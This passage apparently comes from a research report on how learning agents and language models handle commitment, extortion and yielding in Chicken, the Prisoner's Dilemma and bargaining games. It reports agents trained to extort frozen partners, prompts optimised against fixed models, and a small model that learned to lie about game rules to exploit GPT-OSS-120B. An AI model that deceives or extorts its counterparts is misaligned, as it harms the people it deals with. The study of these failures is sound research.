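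Here, one agent learned the best response to an opponent that happened to be slightly bolder, and its yielding rewarded the opponent's boldness, though neither made a threat. The same could happen to a restrained agent that keeps learning after release. Against a driver who always goes straight, every naive update makes the agent more likely to swerve.

### Learning to make the other driver swerve

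In 2018 Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. A LOLA learner takes into account that its opponent is learning too. Let a and b be the settings of the two drivers' policies, and let U and W be the first and second driver's expected payoffs. In Hutter's version, the first driver changes a in the direction of

d/da U(a, b + η · ∂W(a, b)/∂b)

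The term after the plus sign is the learning step that the first driver assumes the second is about to take. Its size depends on the look-ahead rate η, and when η is zero the formula reduces to naive learning. Because the second driver's step depends on a, the first driver can influence that step by changing its own policy. In Chicken this always favours going straight. The more often the first driver goes straight, the more the second driver's next step leans towards swerving, which benefits the first driver.

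Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS) is a more cautious variant. It scales down the part of the update meant to influence the opponent, so that it can never override the part that only accounts for the opponent's predicted next step.

Hutter's agents could also predict how the other would act against them and respond to that prediction, for example by learning to swerve only when they predict that the other will swerve. Predicting the other agent worked very well in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where two LOLA learners with a look-ahead rate of 3 averaged 29.8 points out of the 30 available for mutual cooperation.

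Hutter paired two SOS learners in Chicken, one with a look-ahead rate of 3 and the other with a rate of 1. The learner with the higher rate won by moving towards ignoring its predictions and going straight whatever the other did. The other learned to swerve and averaged 0 points over 100 runs. Hutter compares the winning strategy to throwing the steering wheel out of the window, though the learner could still have changed its policy if its opponent had refused to swerve.

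The table shows the average payoff of LOLA learners with different look-ahead rates after 1,000 learning steps.

| Learner's look-ahead rate | Opponent's rate 1 | Opponent's rate 3 | Opponent's rate 10 | Opponent's rate 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| 30 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

A rate of 3 beats a rate of 1, but a rate of 10 loses to both. According to Hutter, a learner with a high rate assumes its opponent will keep moving a long way in its current direction, which becomes a bad assumption. Someone choosing an agent from this table would pick a rate of 3, but if both sides do so, they average about 21 points each, hardly more than two naive learners.

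### When both drivers expect the other to swerve

*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) tested similar learners with the harsher payoffs from the start of this report, −100 for a crash and −1 for yielding. Two learners using the formula above both swerved at a high look-ahead rate of 0.5. Two learners using Foerster's original LOLA, which approximates this formula, both went straight and crashed, as did two SOS learners.

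Hutter also found that drivers using the approximate versions crash at high look-ahead rates. The approximation estimates the effect of the opponent's next step by extending a straight line from the current payoffs. Over a long step, this can greatly exaggerate the effect, since nobody can swerve more than 100 percent of the time, and that may be why the approximation makes such a difference. Each driver then updates as if the other were about to swerve, so both keep going straight.

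Researchers call this "arrogant" behaviour, and SOS was designed to prevent it. Its safeguard stops the learner's attempt to influence the opponent from overriding the learner's forecast of the opponent's next step. Hutter explains that this fails in Chicken because, when both drivers are going straight, the learner forecasts that the other driver is about to swerve.

One suspected cause of arrogance was that a LOLA learner treats its opponent as naive even when the opponent is also using LOLA. Willi and colleagues designed COLA, or Consistent LOLA, to remove this error. It trains neural networks to produce a pair of updates, each of which correctly accounts for the other. In Chicken at a look-ahead rate of 0.5, the remaining error, called the consistency loss, was 0.03 for COLA and 643 for LOLA. When two COLA learners played each other, both swerved.

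Accurate forecasts can't be the whole explanation. Willi and colleagues also tested a version of LOLA that models an opponent modeling its own opponent, over several levels. It swerved despite a consistency loss of 4,320, while SOS crashed with a lower loss of 475. They also found that consistent learners can still be arrogant in another game, which they call a fundamental open problem.

The result in Chicken therefore depends heavily on the look-ahead rate. In Hutter's experiments with two identical LOLA learners using the exact formula, one yielded to the other at low rates, but at some intermediate rates both most often swerved. With two SOS learners using their exact formula, one ended up yielding at every rate. The rates in the two papers are not directly comparable because the papers use different payoffs and let the agents learn different kinds of policies.

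An agent that looks ahead can also learn to resist. Hutter used an ultimatum game in which a proposer divides $10, either evenly or by keeping $8 and offering $2. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A naive responder learns to accept the $2. A LOLA responder sometimes learns to refuse it more often, because the proposer does better with an even split once the chance of the $2 being accepted falls below five eighths. An SOS responder never learns this. Willi and colleagues found that every method they tested ended in the unfair split at low look-ahead rates, and that only COLA consistently reached the fair one at high rates.

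Refusing benefits the responder in this game because the proposer is also learning. If the proposer's policy could not change, each refusal would cost the responder $2 and gain it nothing.

### Melting Pot's hawks

The bots in Melting Pot have finished learning before the test begins. In repeated Chicken, Agapiou and colleagues trained five agents together for a billion steps each, then paired them with bots they had not encountered. Each agent's familiar partners were thus the four other learners from the same run.

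To build the bots, the researchers trained networks to pursue simple goals by rewarding them for particular events in the game. A bot with a single goal, such as gathering red resources, plays hawk against anyone. Some behaviour is harder to capture in one reward, so the researchers also developed a method called Puppet. They trained one network to follow several goals, switching between them at random during training, and then wrote a short program to choose the goal. A tit-for-tat program, for instance, could set the goal to gathering red after the agent plays hawk and green after it plays dove.

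These hawks are almost fully committed. Every player starts with one resource of each colour, and the proportion of red determines how strongly it plays hawk. A bot that gathers five more reds holds six reds out of seven resources, or 86 percent. The agent can't see what the bot is carrying, so it has to watch what the bot picks up. With Melting Pot's payoffs, dove is the better reply once the opponent's hawk share exceeds one half. That threshold is a quarter in Hutter's game and 1 percent when the crash penalty is 100.

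The best reply depends on the bot. The points below assume both sides play pure hawk or pure dove. The two bots that never forgive come from an eight-player version of the game.

| Bot | Best reply | Agent's points per meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Always dove | Hawk | 5 |
| Always hawk | Dove | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | Alternate hawk and dove | 3.5 on average |
| Dove until the agent plays hawk once, then always hawk | Dove | 3 |
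| Dove until the agent plays hawk twice, then always hawk | Hawk once, then dove | 5 once, then 3 |
| Hawk until punished, then tit-for-tat | Hawk, then alternate | 0 at first, then 3.5 on average |

The best reply to the first two bots is to take advantage of every dove and yield to every hawk. Kokotajlo describes this policy when he calls purely consequentialist agents both "bullies" and "cowards".

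The scoring favours yielding to a bot that always plays hawk. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 usually corresponds to the performance of an "exploiter", an agent trained directly against the bots in that scenario to maximise its own reward. An exploiter's best response to a constant hawk is to yield, so a score near 1 means that the tested agent yields about as reliably as the exploiter. Agapiou and colleagues suggest the bots' average reward as a secondary measure. This would help to reveal capitulation, because a hawk gets 5 points whenever the agent yields.

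Agapiou and colleagues published a learning curve for each Chicken scenario and an average across the scenarios for each training method. ACB, a standard method, had the highest average score over the whole suite, ahead of two more elaborate methods. They list the games where scores were near random, and Chicken is not among them. In most of the other games, the trained agents beat random play but left a lot of room for improvement. An average over the Chicken scenarios would be hard to interpret because it combines bots that the agent should yield to with bots that it should punish.

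The versions of these agents that shared reward with their training partners do not represent restrained agents well in Chicken. A hawk and a dove earn more in total than two doves, so agents that share reward do best when one plays hawk and the other plays dove.

Results from Territory, another Melting Pot game, suggest that training partners can strongly influence an agent's behaviour. Players paint walls to claim them and can knock one another out of the game. To build a bot that was aggressive but still pursued the game's ordinary reward, the researchers trained it alongside agents that received extra reward for attacking. The bot received no such reward, but it also became aggressive and often invaded its neighbours' territory. The researchers describe this as a way to build bots, not as a controlled experiment, but it gives some reason to expect that restraint learned among gentle partners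 would also depend on those partners.

### Language models that hear of a commitment

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 short scenarios about high-stakes decisions, such as whether to limit autonomous weapons. Of these, 379 had the structure of Chicken. Each model chose for both sides separately, without seeing the other side's choice. On average, both sides took the cautious option in 77 percent of the Chicken cases.

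The researchers then added a commitment to the scenarios and retested six of the models. The models read either that the other side had sent a private message saying what it intended to do, or that it had signed a binding contract with penalties for breaking it. In Chicken, mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with the message and 38 percent with the contract.

The message and the contract both committed the other driver to swerve, so these crashes don't show models escalating against a driver committed to going straight. Each model was told that the other driver would swerve, and the best response to that is to go straight. Both models often did so, and crashed. An enforced contract would have prevented these crashes by making at least one driver swerve. The experiment's design therefore explains part of the crash rate, but not the models' willingness to exploit a driver who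 had promised to yield.

Messages and contracts improved results somewhat across all the games combined. This makes sense in a game like Stag Hunt, where the best response to a partner who will cooperate is to cooperate.

Other results suggest why the models had been cautious before. Cobben and colleagues classified the written reasoning of four models and found that concern about preventing catastrophe was more common in Chicken than in any other game. When they removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs, cooperation fell by 47 percentage points on average in the Prisoner's Dilemma but rose by 2 in Chicken. The models may therefore have swerved mainly because they feared a crash, which no longer restrained them once they read that the other side would swerve. The same fear would lead them to yield to a driver committed to going straight, but none of the added messages or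 contracts described such a driver.

Cobben and colleagues also report results for mixed pairs of models, which they calculated by combining choices each model had made separately. In Chicken, Claude 4.5 Opus reached the best joint outcome 8.2 percentage points less often with other models than with itself, while Qwen3 8B, a much less cautious model, reached it 19 points more often. These figures show how often the models' usual choices conflict, but not how any model responds to an aggressive opponent, because no model was told which one it was playing.

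### Fixed and responsive hawks

A fixed hawk goes straight regardless of who you are or what you do, while a responsive hawk goes straight because it expects you to yield and would have swerved if it had expected you not to. Both may be equally unable to turn by the time you meet them. Hutter's winning SOS learner and Melting Pot's hawk bot would look much the same in a single game, but the SOS learner became a hawk while its opponent was learning to give way.

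We can calculate how much this matters for an agent whose policy everyone knows in advance. Suppose a fraction f of its counterparts always play hawk, and the rest play hawk only if it earns them more points. If the agent always yields to hawks, every counterpart plays hawk, and the agent gets 2 points each time under Melting Pot's payoffs. If it always answers hawk with hawk, it crashes with the fixed hawks and gets 0. The others play dove, and the agent gets 3 from each of them by playing dove too. Its average is then 3(1 − f), which is more than 2 when f is less than one third.

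With Hutter's payoffs, always refusing to swerve is worthwhile only if fewer than half of opponents will never swerve. If a crash loses 100 points and yielding loses 1, that limit falls to 1 percent, though refusing only some of the time can greatly reduce the losses from resisting. Always refusing could therefore be sensible in Melting Pot and disastrous in a game with a worse crash, even against the same mix of opponents.

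The calculation also assumes that responsive hawks learn the agent's policy before they commit, and that they interpret it correctly. The crashes between approximate LOLA learners show how this can fail. Those learners respond to each other, but each keeps predicting that the other will give way, so neither swerves when the other holds course.

A bot that always plays hawk cannot test any of this, because it will go straight no matter how the agent has treated others. An agent that trains against such bots will learn to yield, which is right against them but hurts the agent against counterparts that commit because they expect it to yield.

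## Agents trained to adapt to anyone, and the opponents that extort them

If an agent trained with one kind of partner does badly with others, an obvious remedy is to train it with many kinds, as Fictitious Co-Play does in Overcooked. A further step is to have the agent work out during a game what sort of opponent it faces and adapt. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Marissa Weis and colleagues at Google trained agents that do this well against a wide range of fixed strategies. They then trained a second agent against one of these agents, and the second agent learned to exploit the first one's readiness to adapt.

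### How variety produces an adaptable agent

The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, repeated for 100 rounds. In each round, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

A learning agent plays half its games against another learner and half against randomly generated fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers draw each probability uniformly from 0 to 1. The agent is not told which kind of opponent it faces, so it has to infer this from the moves it has seen.

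As with Melting Pot's bots, the best response depends on the opponent. Against one that always cooperates, defecting every time earns 2 points a round. Against tit-for-tat, defecting earns 2 points once and then nothing, so cooperating for 1 point a round is much better. An agent that always plays the same way will do badly against many of its opponents, so training rewards agents for finding out which kind of opponent they face.

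Weis and colleagues used two learning methods. One was A2C, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The other was their own, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), in which a network learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves. To choose a move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and estimate the total reward Q that would follow from each option. It then plays each move with a probability proportional to

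(predicted probability of the move) × exp(0.01 × Q)

Even a 15-point advantage raises a move's relative odds by only about 16 percent. The agent improves in many small steps because the researchers repeatedly retrain the network on the games it has just played. PPI approximates an idealised agent from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). That idealised agent has to predict its own actions because it is part of the world it is trying to predict.

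In the first experiment, a PPI agent trained only against random fixed strategies. When tested on particular strategies, it moved to the best response within a single game. Its weights did not change during that game, so it adapted through its memory of the rounds so far, a process called in-context learning. Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

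### How an extortion strategy works

The idea of extortion in this game comes from Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. In their version, mutual cooperation pays 3 points each and mutual defection pays 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They discovered strategies that look only at the previous round and yet fix the relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does:

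extorter's score − 1 = χ × (victim's score − 1)

The 1 is each player's payoff from mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor. When χ is 3, the extorter's gain over that payoff is always three times the victim's.

One such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after only the extorter did, 7/26 after only the victim did, and never after both defected. Suppose the victim cooperates in every round, so that only the 11/13 and the 7/26 matter. If c is the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates, then in the long run

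c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c)

which gives c = 7/11. The victim gets 3 points in those rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 points in seven rounds out of eleven and 5 in the other four, for an average of 41/11, or about 3.73.

The same method gives the long-run scores for other ways of responding to this extorter.

| How the victim plays | Victim's score | Extorter's score |
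|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always cooperates | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The victim does best by cooperating fully, though this benefits the extorter three times as much. Press and Dyson simulated an extorter with a factor of 5 against a player that kept making small changes to its strategy to raise its own score. In every run they tried, the extorter ended up with its maximum of 3.94 points and the player with 1.59.

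Press and Dyson prove that against an opponent that remembers only one round, a player with a longer memory scores exactly the same as some player that also remembers only one round. An agent that studies all 100 rounds can find its best response sooner, but it still can't escape the relation that an extortioner enforces between their scores.

A victim can refuse extortion by switching from full cooperation to tit-for-tat, which lowers its own score by 0.91 points a round and the extorter's by 2.73. As in Hutter's ultimatum game, refusing makes sense only if the other side may still lower its demand. An extorter that has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, is a committed opponent and won't lower its demand.

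Experiments disagree on how people respond to extortion. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which people cooperated only half as often with extortionate strategies as with generous ones, so generosity earned more. The 2015 paper reports that extortion earned more, and suggests that people in the earlier experiment may have had too little opportunity to learn. If that is right, people resist extortion at first and give in as they learn which choices earn them more.

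### Training an extorter

Weis and colleagues froze the agent that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies and trained a new agent solely against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one through ordinary reward, without being programmed to do so. Because the frozen agent would move towards whatever earned it the most reward, the new agent learned to make cooperation rewarding for it while keeping most of the benefit for itself.

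The new agent earned about 0.9 points a round with PPI and about 1.25 with A2C. Mutual cooperation would have earned it 1. The payoffs imply that the A2C victim averaged at most about 0.5, and the PPI extorter also earned more than its victim. The researchers can't tell whether the A2C victim was easier to exploit or the A2C extorter was better at exploiting. They describe the A2C extorter's play as irregular, more like a complex attack on one particular agent than a general method of extortion.

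Training against a varied pool can therefore cure partner overfitting and also teach an agent to capitulate. To do well against random fixed strategies, an agent must treat its opponent's behaviour as fixed and respond as well as it can. An opponent that knows this can choose the behaviour that draws the response it wants. Commitment restraint could make an agent more vulnerable still, because a restrained agent waits to learn about the other side before binding itself. If it then simply plays the best response to what it has learned, it follows the second policy from the start of this report, "wait, then yield", and the opponent dictates the outcome.

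*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found this vulnerability in agents that adapt more slowly. It paired naive learners with learning-aware agents. A naive learner saw only the current game and updated its policy between games. A learning-aware agent saw many games in a row, so it could observe how its partner's behaviour changed. Its training also gave it credit for the effect of its moves on the partner's later updates. The learning-aware agents learned to extort the naive ones, even when they started out always defecting.

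The learning-aware agents defected little in the early games, while the naive partner learned to cooperate, then exploited that cooperation towards the end. A developer who watched only the early games would have mistaken the agents for accommodating partners.

### The same weakness in language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) repeated this kind of experiment with two copies of Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the "shaper", updated only after the naive learner had updated five times, and its prompt included a running count of past outcomes.

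| Game | Two naive learners, average each | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

When two naive learners played Chicken, one always ended up yielding, as in Hutter's experiments, but which one varied from run to run. The shaper got the better role every time because, early in training, it sharply reduced how often it swerved.

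The Prisoner's Dilemma result is worse for the victim than anything in Press and Dyson's theory. Their extorter has to leave its victim better off than under mutual defection, or the victim has no reason to cooperate. Here the naive learner ended up earning 0.10 points a round, but could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The learner did not reliably find the best response, and the shaper exploited that too. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept its partner cooperating, and then slowly reduced it further.

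Garcia Segura and colleagues also varied how cooperative the naive learner was at the start. Against more cooperative partners, the shaper reduced its cooperation faster and further. The partners' final scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged only from 0.01 to 0.07, too narrow to show that the more cooperative ones ended up worse off. This is still a warning for restraint training, because an agent that already tends to cooperate seems to need less inducement before an opponent can exploit it. The model is very small by current standards, and the agents could answer only with a single token per move, so they couldn't argue or explain themselves.

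Larger models can also lose to an opponent whose prompts have been optimised against them. In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over 100 points. Each side had costs of 30, so a deal left 40 points of profit to share, and no deal left both with zero. The researchers kept the target model fixed and searched for prompts that made its opponent earn more. Before the search, the opponent averaged between 20.25 and 22 points against the six target models, close to an even split. Afterwards it averaged between 39.10 and 65.

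Anything above 40 means the target accepted a deal worse than no deal. GPT-5.2 lost 13.10 points a game on average while its opponent gained 39.10. Those figures add up to 26, and every deal yields 40 in total, so GPT-5.2 must have made a deal in only 13 of the 20 games. By the same arithmetic, the other five models accepted a deal every time.

These models were not playing a best response, because refusing would have been better for them. The opponent often succeeded by making false claims about the rules, and falling for those is a different weakness from yielding to a real commitment. But as in Weis and colleagues' experiment, one side stayed fixed while the other practised against it. Every target had looked like a fair bargainer against an unpractised opponent, so a test against such an opponent can be misleading.

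Wang and colleagues used a simple repair: they had each target model summarise its worst losses as a short list of rules, then added those rules to its prompt. All six targets then made a profit against the same opponent, averaging between 1.55 and 9.30 points, still much less than an even split of 20. In preliminary tests, most of the repaired models also held up when the researchers optimised the opponent again, though some needed further rounds of repair.

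### How two extorters can learn to cooperate

Weis and colleagues' main result is more hopeful than their extortion experiment. They took two agents that had learned to extort the frozen adapter and trained them against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game and from one game to the next.

Press and Dyson's numbers help explain why. The victim of an extortion strategy scores more by cooperating than by defecting, 1.91 against 1 in the example above. When two extorters meet and both keep learning, each therefore has a reason to cooperate more, and they get 3 points each if both end up cooperating fully. But if their strategies are fixed with an extortion factor of 3, each would need to gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything. They end up defecting for good, because neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected.

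The full training pool combines these pressures by mixing learners with random fixed strategies. The fixed strategies force each learner to stay adaptable, which makes it worth extorting, and the other learners try to extort it. Early in training, learners of both types tried to extort other learners at the start of a game. Cooperation then rose, and by the end the learners cooperated with each other. These results held on average across ten random seeds with both learning methods.

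Two variations ended in mutual defection. In one, the researchers told the agent at the start of each game whether its opponent was a learner or a fixed strategy, and gave it the probabilities for any fixed strategy. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only against another learner. According to Weis and colleagues, neither variation gave the agents a reason to learn to infer their opponent's strategy and adapt to it during a game. An agent that doesn't adapt can't be extorted in this way, so its opponent had nothing to gain by moving away from constant defection.

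The second variation is harder to interpret for PPI, because the researchers also replaced the games between random strategies in its initial training data with random moves. A2C had no such initial training and also ended in defection, so changing the opponents was enough to produce defection in its case. The first variation may matter more in practice, because companies that deploy agents will often know whose agent they are dealing with. In this experiment, that knowledge removed the mechanism that led to cooperation.

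These agents had not become generally cooperative either. When the partly trained agents recognised a fixed opponent that didn't respond to defection as tit-for-tat would, they defected much of the time. They cooperated with other learners because those learners could influence them in return. A patient agent that never punished would have fared badly against them.

### Does mutual pressure protect a finished agent?

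Earlier evidence for mutual pressure comes from Meulemans and colleagues, who found that learning-aware agents become cooperative when they meet each other after learning to extort naive ones. A mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents also reached cooperation, while a group of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

They obtained similar results in CleanUp-lite, a two-player game adapted from Melting Pot. Players earn points by picking apples, which grow faster when someone spends time cleaning a nearby river, and either player can zap the other to freeze it for a while. After training in a mixed group, learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained with earlier methods. Naive agents still did more than their share of the cleaning, but they earned more with a learning-aware partner than with partners trained with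 the earlier methods, much as Press and Dyson's victim does better than it would under mutual defection.

But the pressure doesn't always lead to cooperation. Some of Weis and colleagues' pairs of A2C extorters moved towards cooperation and then fell back into defection, depending on the random seed. Meulemans and colleagues tested LOLA, the method from the Chicken experiments that predicts an opponent's next learning steps. Two LOLA agents cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they predicted a few steps ahead. When they predicted many steps ahead, each tried to extort the other and both scored badly because, as in Chicken, the long forecast no longer matched the actual opponent.

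A released agent has a more basic problem, because its weights may be fixed while strangers practise against it for as long as they like. In the mixed pool, an extorted learner's weights keep changing, and it may begin to extort in return. Weis and colleagues produced their extorter by training it against an agent with fixed weights. They do not report training a new one against an agent from the full pool, which would show whether that agent had learned to resist extortion or only to cooperate with others from the same pool. The random strategies could hardly have taught it to resist, since they were not chosen to exploit anyone and a random draw has essentially no chance of producing an exact extortion strategy.

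Mistakes made while learning are also less damaging in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Chicken game at the start of this report. With Weis and colleagues' payoffs, a whole game of mutual defection leaves each player 100 points worse off than cooperation would. In Chicken, a player loses that much in a single crash. Two extorters can therefore tolerate clashing for a while before they learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in Chicken. If a stranger makes a single ultimatum and there are no further rounds, neither side has time to shape the other.

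An agent could instead learn not to adapt. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) describes "unbending" strategies, against which an extorter gets its highest score by being fair. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that a strategy tuned by a search algorithm has this property under the payoffs Press and Dyson used.

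A generous unbending strategy falls short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation by a fixed multiple of the other player's shortfall, for example twice as much. One such strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation, and cooperates 30 percent of the time after being exploited, 80 percent after exploiting the other player, and 20 percent after mutual defection. When it plays the extorter, the two get the following scores.

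| Extortion factor | Extorter against full cooperator | Full cooperator | Extorter against unbending player | Unbending player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 2.20 | 1.40 |

Demanding more raises the extorter's score against the full cooperator but lowers it against the unbending player. With a factor of 3, the unbending player scores 0.51 points a round less by resisting than it would by cooperating fully. If the extorter responds by becoming fair, the unbending player then scores 1.09 points a round more than it would by cooperating fully with the extorter, so about half a round of fair play makes up for each round of resistance. If the extorter never changes, the loss continues for as long as they play.

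Training against random fixed strategies discourages an agent from this kind of resistance, as training against Melting Pot's constant hawks would. To learn when resistance is worthwhile, an agent would also need to train against opponents that try to extort it and give up when they fail.

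## Language models trained to cooperate, then paired with greedy ones

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* is the closest test of the transfer question with language models. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues published it in November 2025 and have since revised it. They trained some models to cooperate with copies of themselves, trained others to pursue only their own reward, and then had the two kinds play each other. The cooperative models did almost perfectly among themselves but lost badly to the greedy ones. The team also tried a training method that teaches a model to punish greed and then forgive it.

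### A round of Trust-and-Split

The researchers built a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split, in which two players, Alice and Bob, divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. At the start of a round, each player gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors. If Alice has paper and Bob has rock, each coin is worth 10 points to Alice and 1 point to Bob, because paper beats rock. Neither knows this yet, because neither can see the other's hand.

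Each player then sends the other a message, which may be true or false. Next, both players simultaneously request between zero and ten coins. If the requests add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for. Otherwise the game divides the coins in proportion to the requests. It then reveals both hands and both requests, so each player can see whether the other lied or made a greedy request.

If both are honest and cooperative, Alice asks for ten coins and Bob asks for none. Alice earns 100 points and Bob earns nothing, but Bob will have the better hand about half the time, so each averages 50 points a round. If both always ask for ten coins, they get five each. The player with the better hand then earns 50 points and the other earns 5, for an average of 27.5.

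### Cooperators against greedy agents

Piche and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct in self-play. They produced cooperators by rewarding each copy for the sum of both copies' points, and greedy agents by rewarding each copy only for its own points. They trained eight agents of each kind from different random seeds. The cooperators averaged 49.9 points with one another, almost the maximum, but 17.5 against the greedy agents, which averaged 50.6.

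Part of this loss follows from the reward. Suppose a cooperator has the worse hand and its opponent asks for ten coins. If the cooperator asks for nothing, the two earn 100 points in total, but if it also asks for ten, they earn 55. Rewarding the combined score therefore discourages retaliation. Restraint training could have a similar effect if penalizing binding moves also made the agent less willing to refuse a bad deal.

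But the reward doesn't explain the whole loss. A cooperator that always asked for ten coins with the better hand would get at least five of them, so it would average at least 25 points a round overall. The cooperators fell 7.5 points short of that, so they must sometimes have asked for fewer than ten coins when they had the better hand. This also lowered the two sides' combined score, which the cooperators had been trained to raise, from a possible 77.5 to 68.1. The averages don't show why the cooperators asked for less, but partner overfitting is a plausible cause, since a trained cooperator would rarely have seen a partner ask for ten coins with the worse hand.

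Small neural networks had already shown the same weakness. In *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues trained networks on the players' summed rewards in a game about dividing items. The networks did well with each other but never learned to retaliate, and ordinary self-interested learners exploited them.

These cooperators are not restrained agents in this report's sense, because players in Trust-and-Split cannot bind themselves, and the cooperators learned to value the other side's points rather than to deliberate. The greedy agents make no threats, but an opponent that asks for everything every round has much the same effect as a committed one. The cooperators had trained only with accommodating partners, and against the greedy agents they came closer to giving in than to abandoning restraint.

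### Ordinary training makes models greedy

Piche and colleagues trained the greedy agents with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. The model plays several games from the same starting point, and training makes its choices in the higher-scoring games more likely. They trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on three games: the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Trust-and-Split, and Split No-Comm, in which the players divide hats, books and balls without talking but can see how much each item is worth to the other.

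Every model family became greedy in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started with higher scores than greedy play would earn, but their scores gradually fell. In the two bargaining games, the Qwen models improved briefly before collapsing, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and became greedy right away. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

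A player who asks for more coins gets more, whatever the other player asks for. Like the naive learners in Chicken, GRPO treats the partner's behaviour as fixed, so it keeps training the model to ask for more.

Cooperation can also change from one version of a model to the next. Across the 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, it fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent in OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent in Google's. A developer therefore can't assume that a patient model's successor will also be patient.

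### How a small model exploited a larger one

Piche and colleagues next trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, whose weights they kept frozen. Qwen did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, and the gap kept growing.

The smaller model did this partly by lying about who had the better hand. In one kind of exchange, GPT-OSS-120B had rock and the smaller model had scissors. The smaller model claimed that scissors beat rock, which would make the coins worth more to it, and said GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Its reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether the other player might be lying.

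A single run against GPT-5 Nano had the same result after about 150 steps. Both targets were set to low reasoning effort, so they may have been easier to fool than usual. The two models cooperate at very different rates in other tests. *The Memory Curse* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 93.8 to 100 percent of Prisoner's Dilemma rounds when it answered without reasoning. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate in the 25-model study was 1.5 percent. The tests are not directly comparable, but being uncooperative evidently doesn't protect a model against an opponent that has practised lying to it.

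Training rewarded the smaller model only for earning points, not for lying. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that the same kind of training also increased deception in price bargaining, again without rewarding it.

Models not trained against each other also respond to exploitation in very different ways. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models in 30-round games against fixed strategies of the kind Press and Dyson discovered, some extortionate and some generous. Llama-3.1-8B, a model trained to follow instructions, cooperated more with extorters than with generous partners. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this "passive compliance".

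On average, three models trained to reason before answering cooperated 29 percentage points less with extorters than with generous partners, although one of the three cooperated at nearly the same rate with both. Their games against extorters tended to end near mutual defection. When the researchers reminded one of these models, Qwen3-8B, that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total, the difference rose from 53 to 80 points. It then kept cooperating with generous partners, but its cooperation with extorters still collapsed. The same reminder did not help an instruction-following model. The same restraint training might therefore produce an agent that gives in or one that retaliates, depending on which of these models it starts from.

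### How Advantage Alignment works

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2024, changes what an agent gets credit for during training. Its basic quantity is the advantage, which measures how much better a player did after a move than it could have expected to do. Let A₁(t) be the agent's own advantage in round t and A₂(t) the other player's. The agent's credit for what it did in round t is

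A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S(t)

where S(t) is the sum of γ^(t−k) × A₁(k) over all earlier rounds k. Training makes the agent's choices in round t more likely if the credit is positive and less likely if it is negative.

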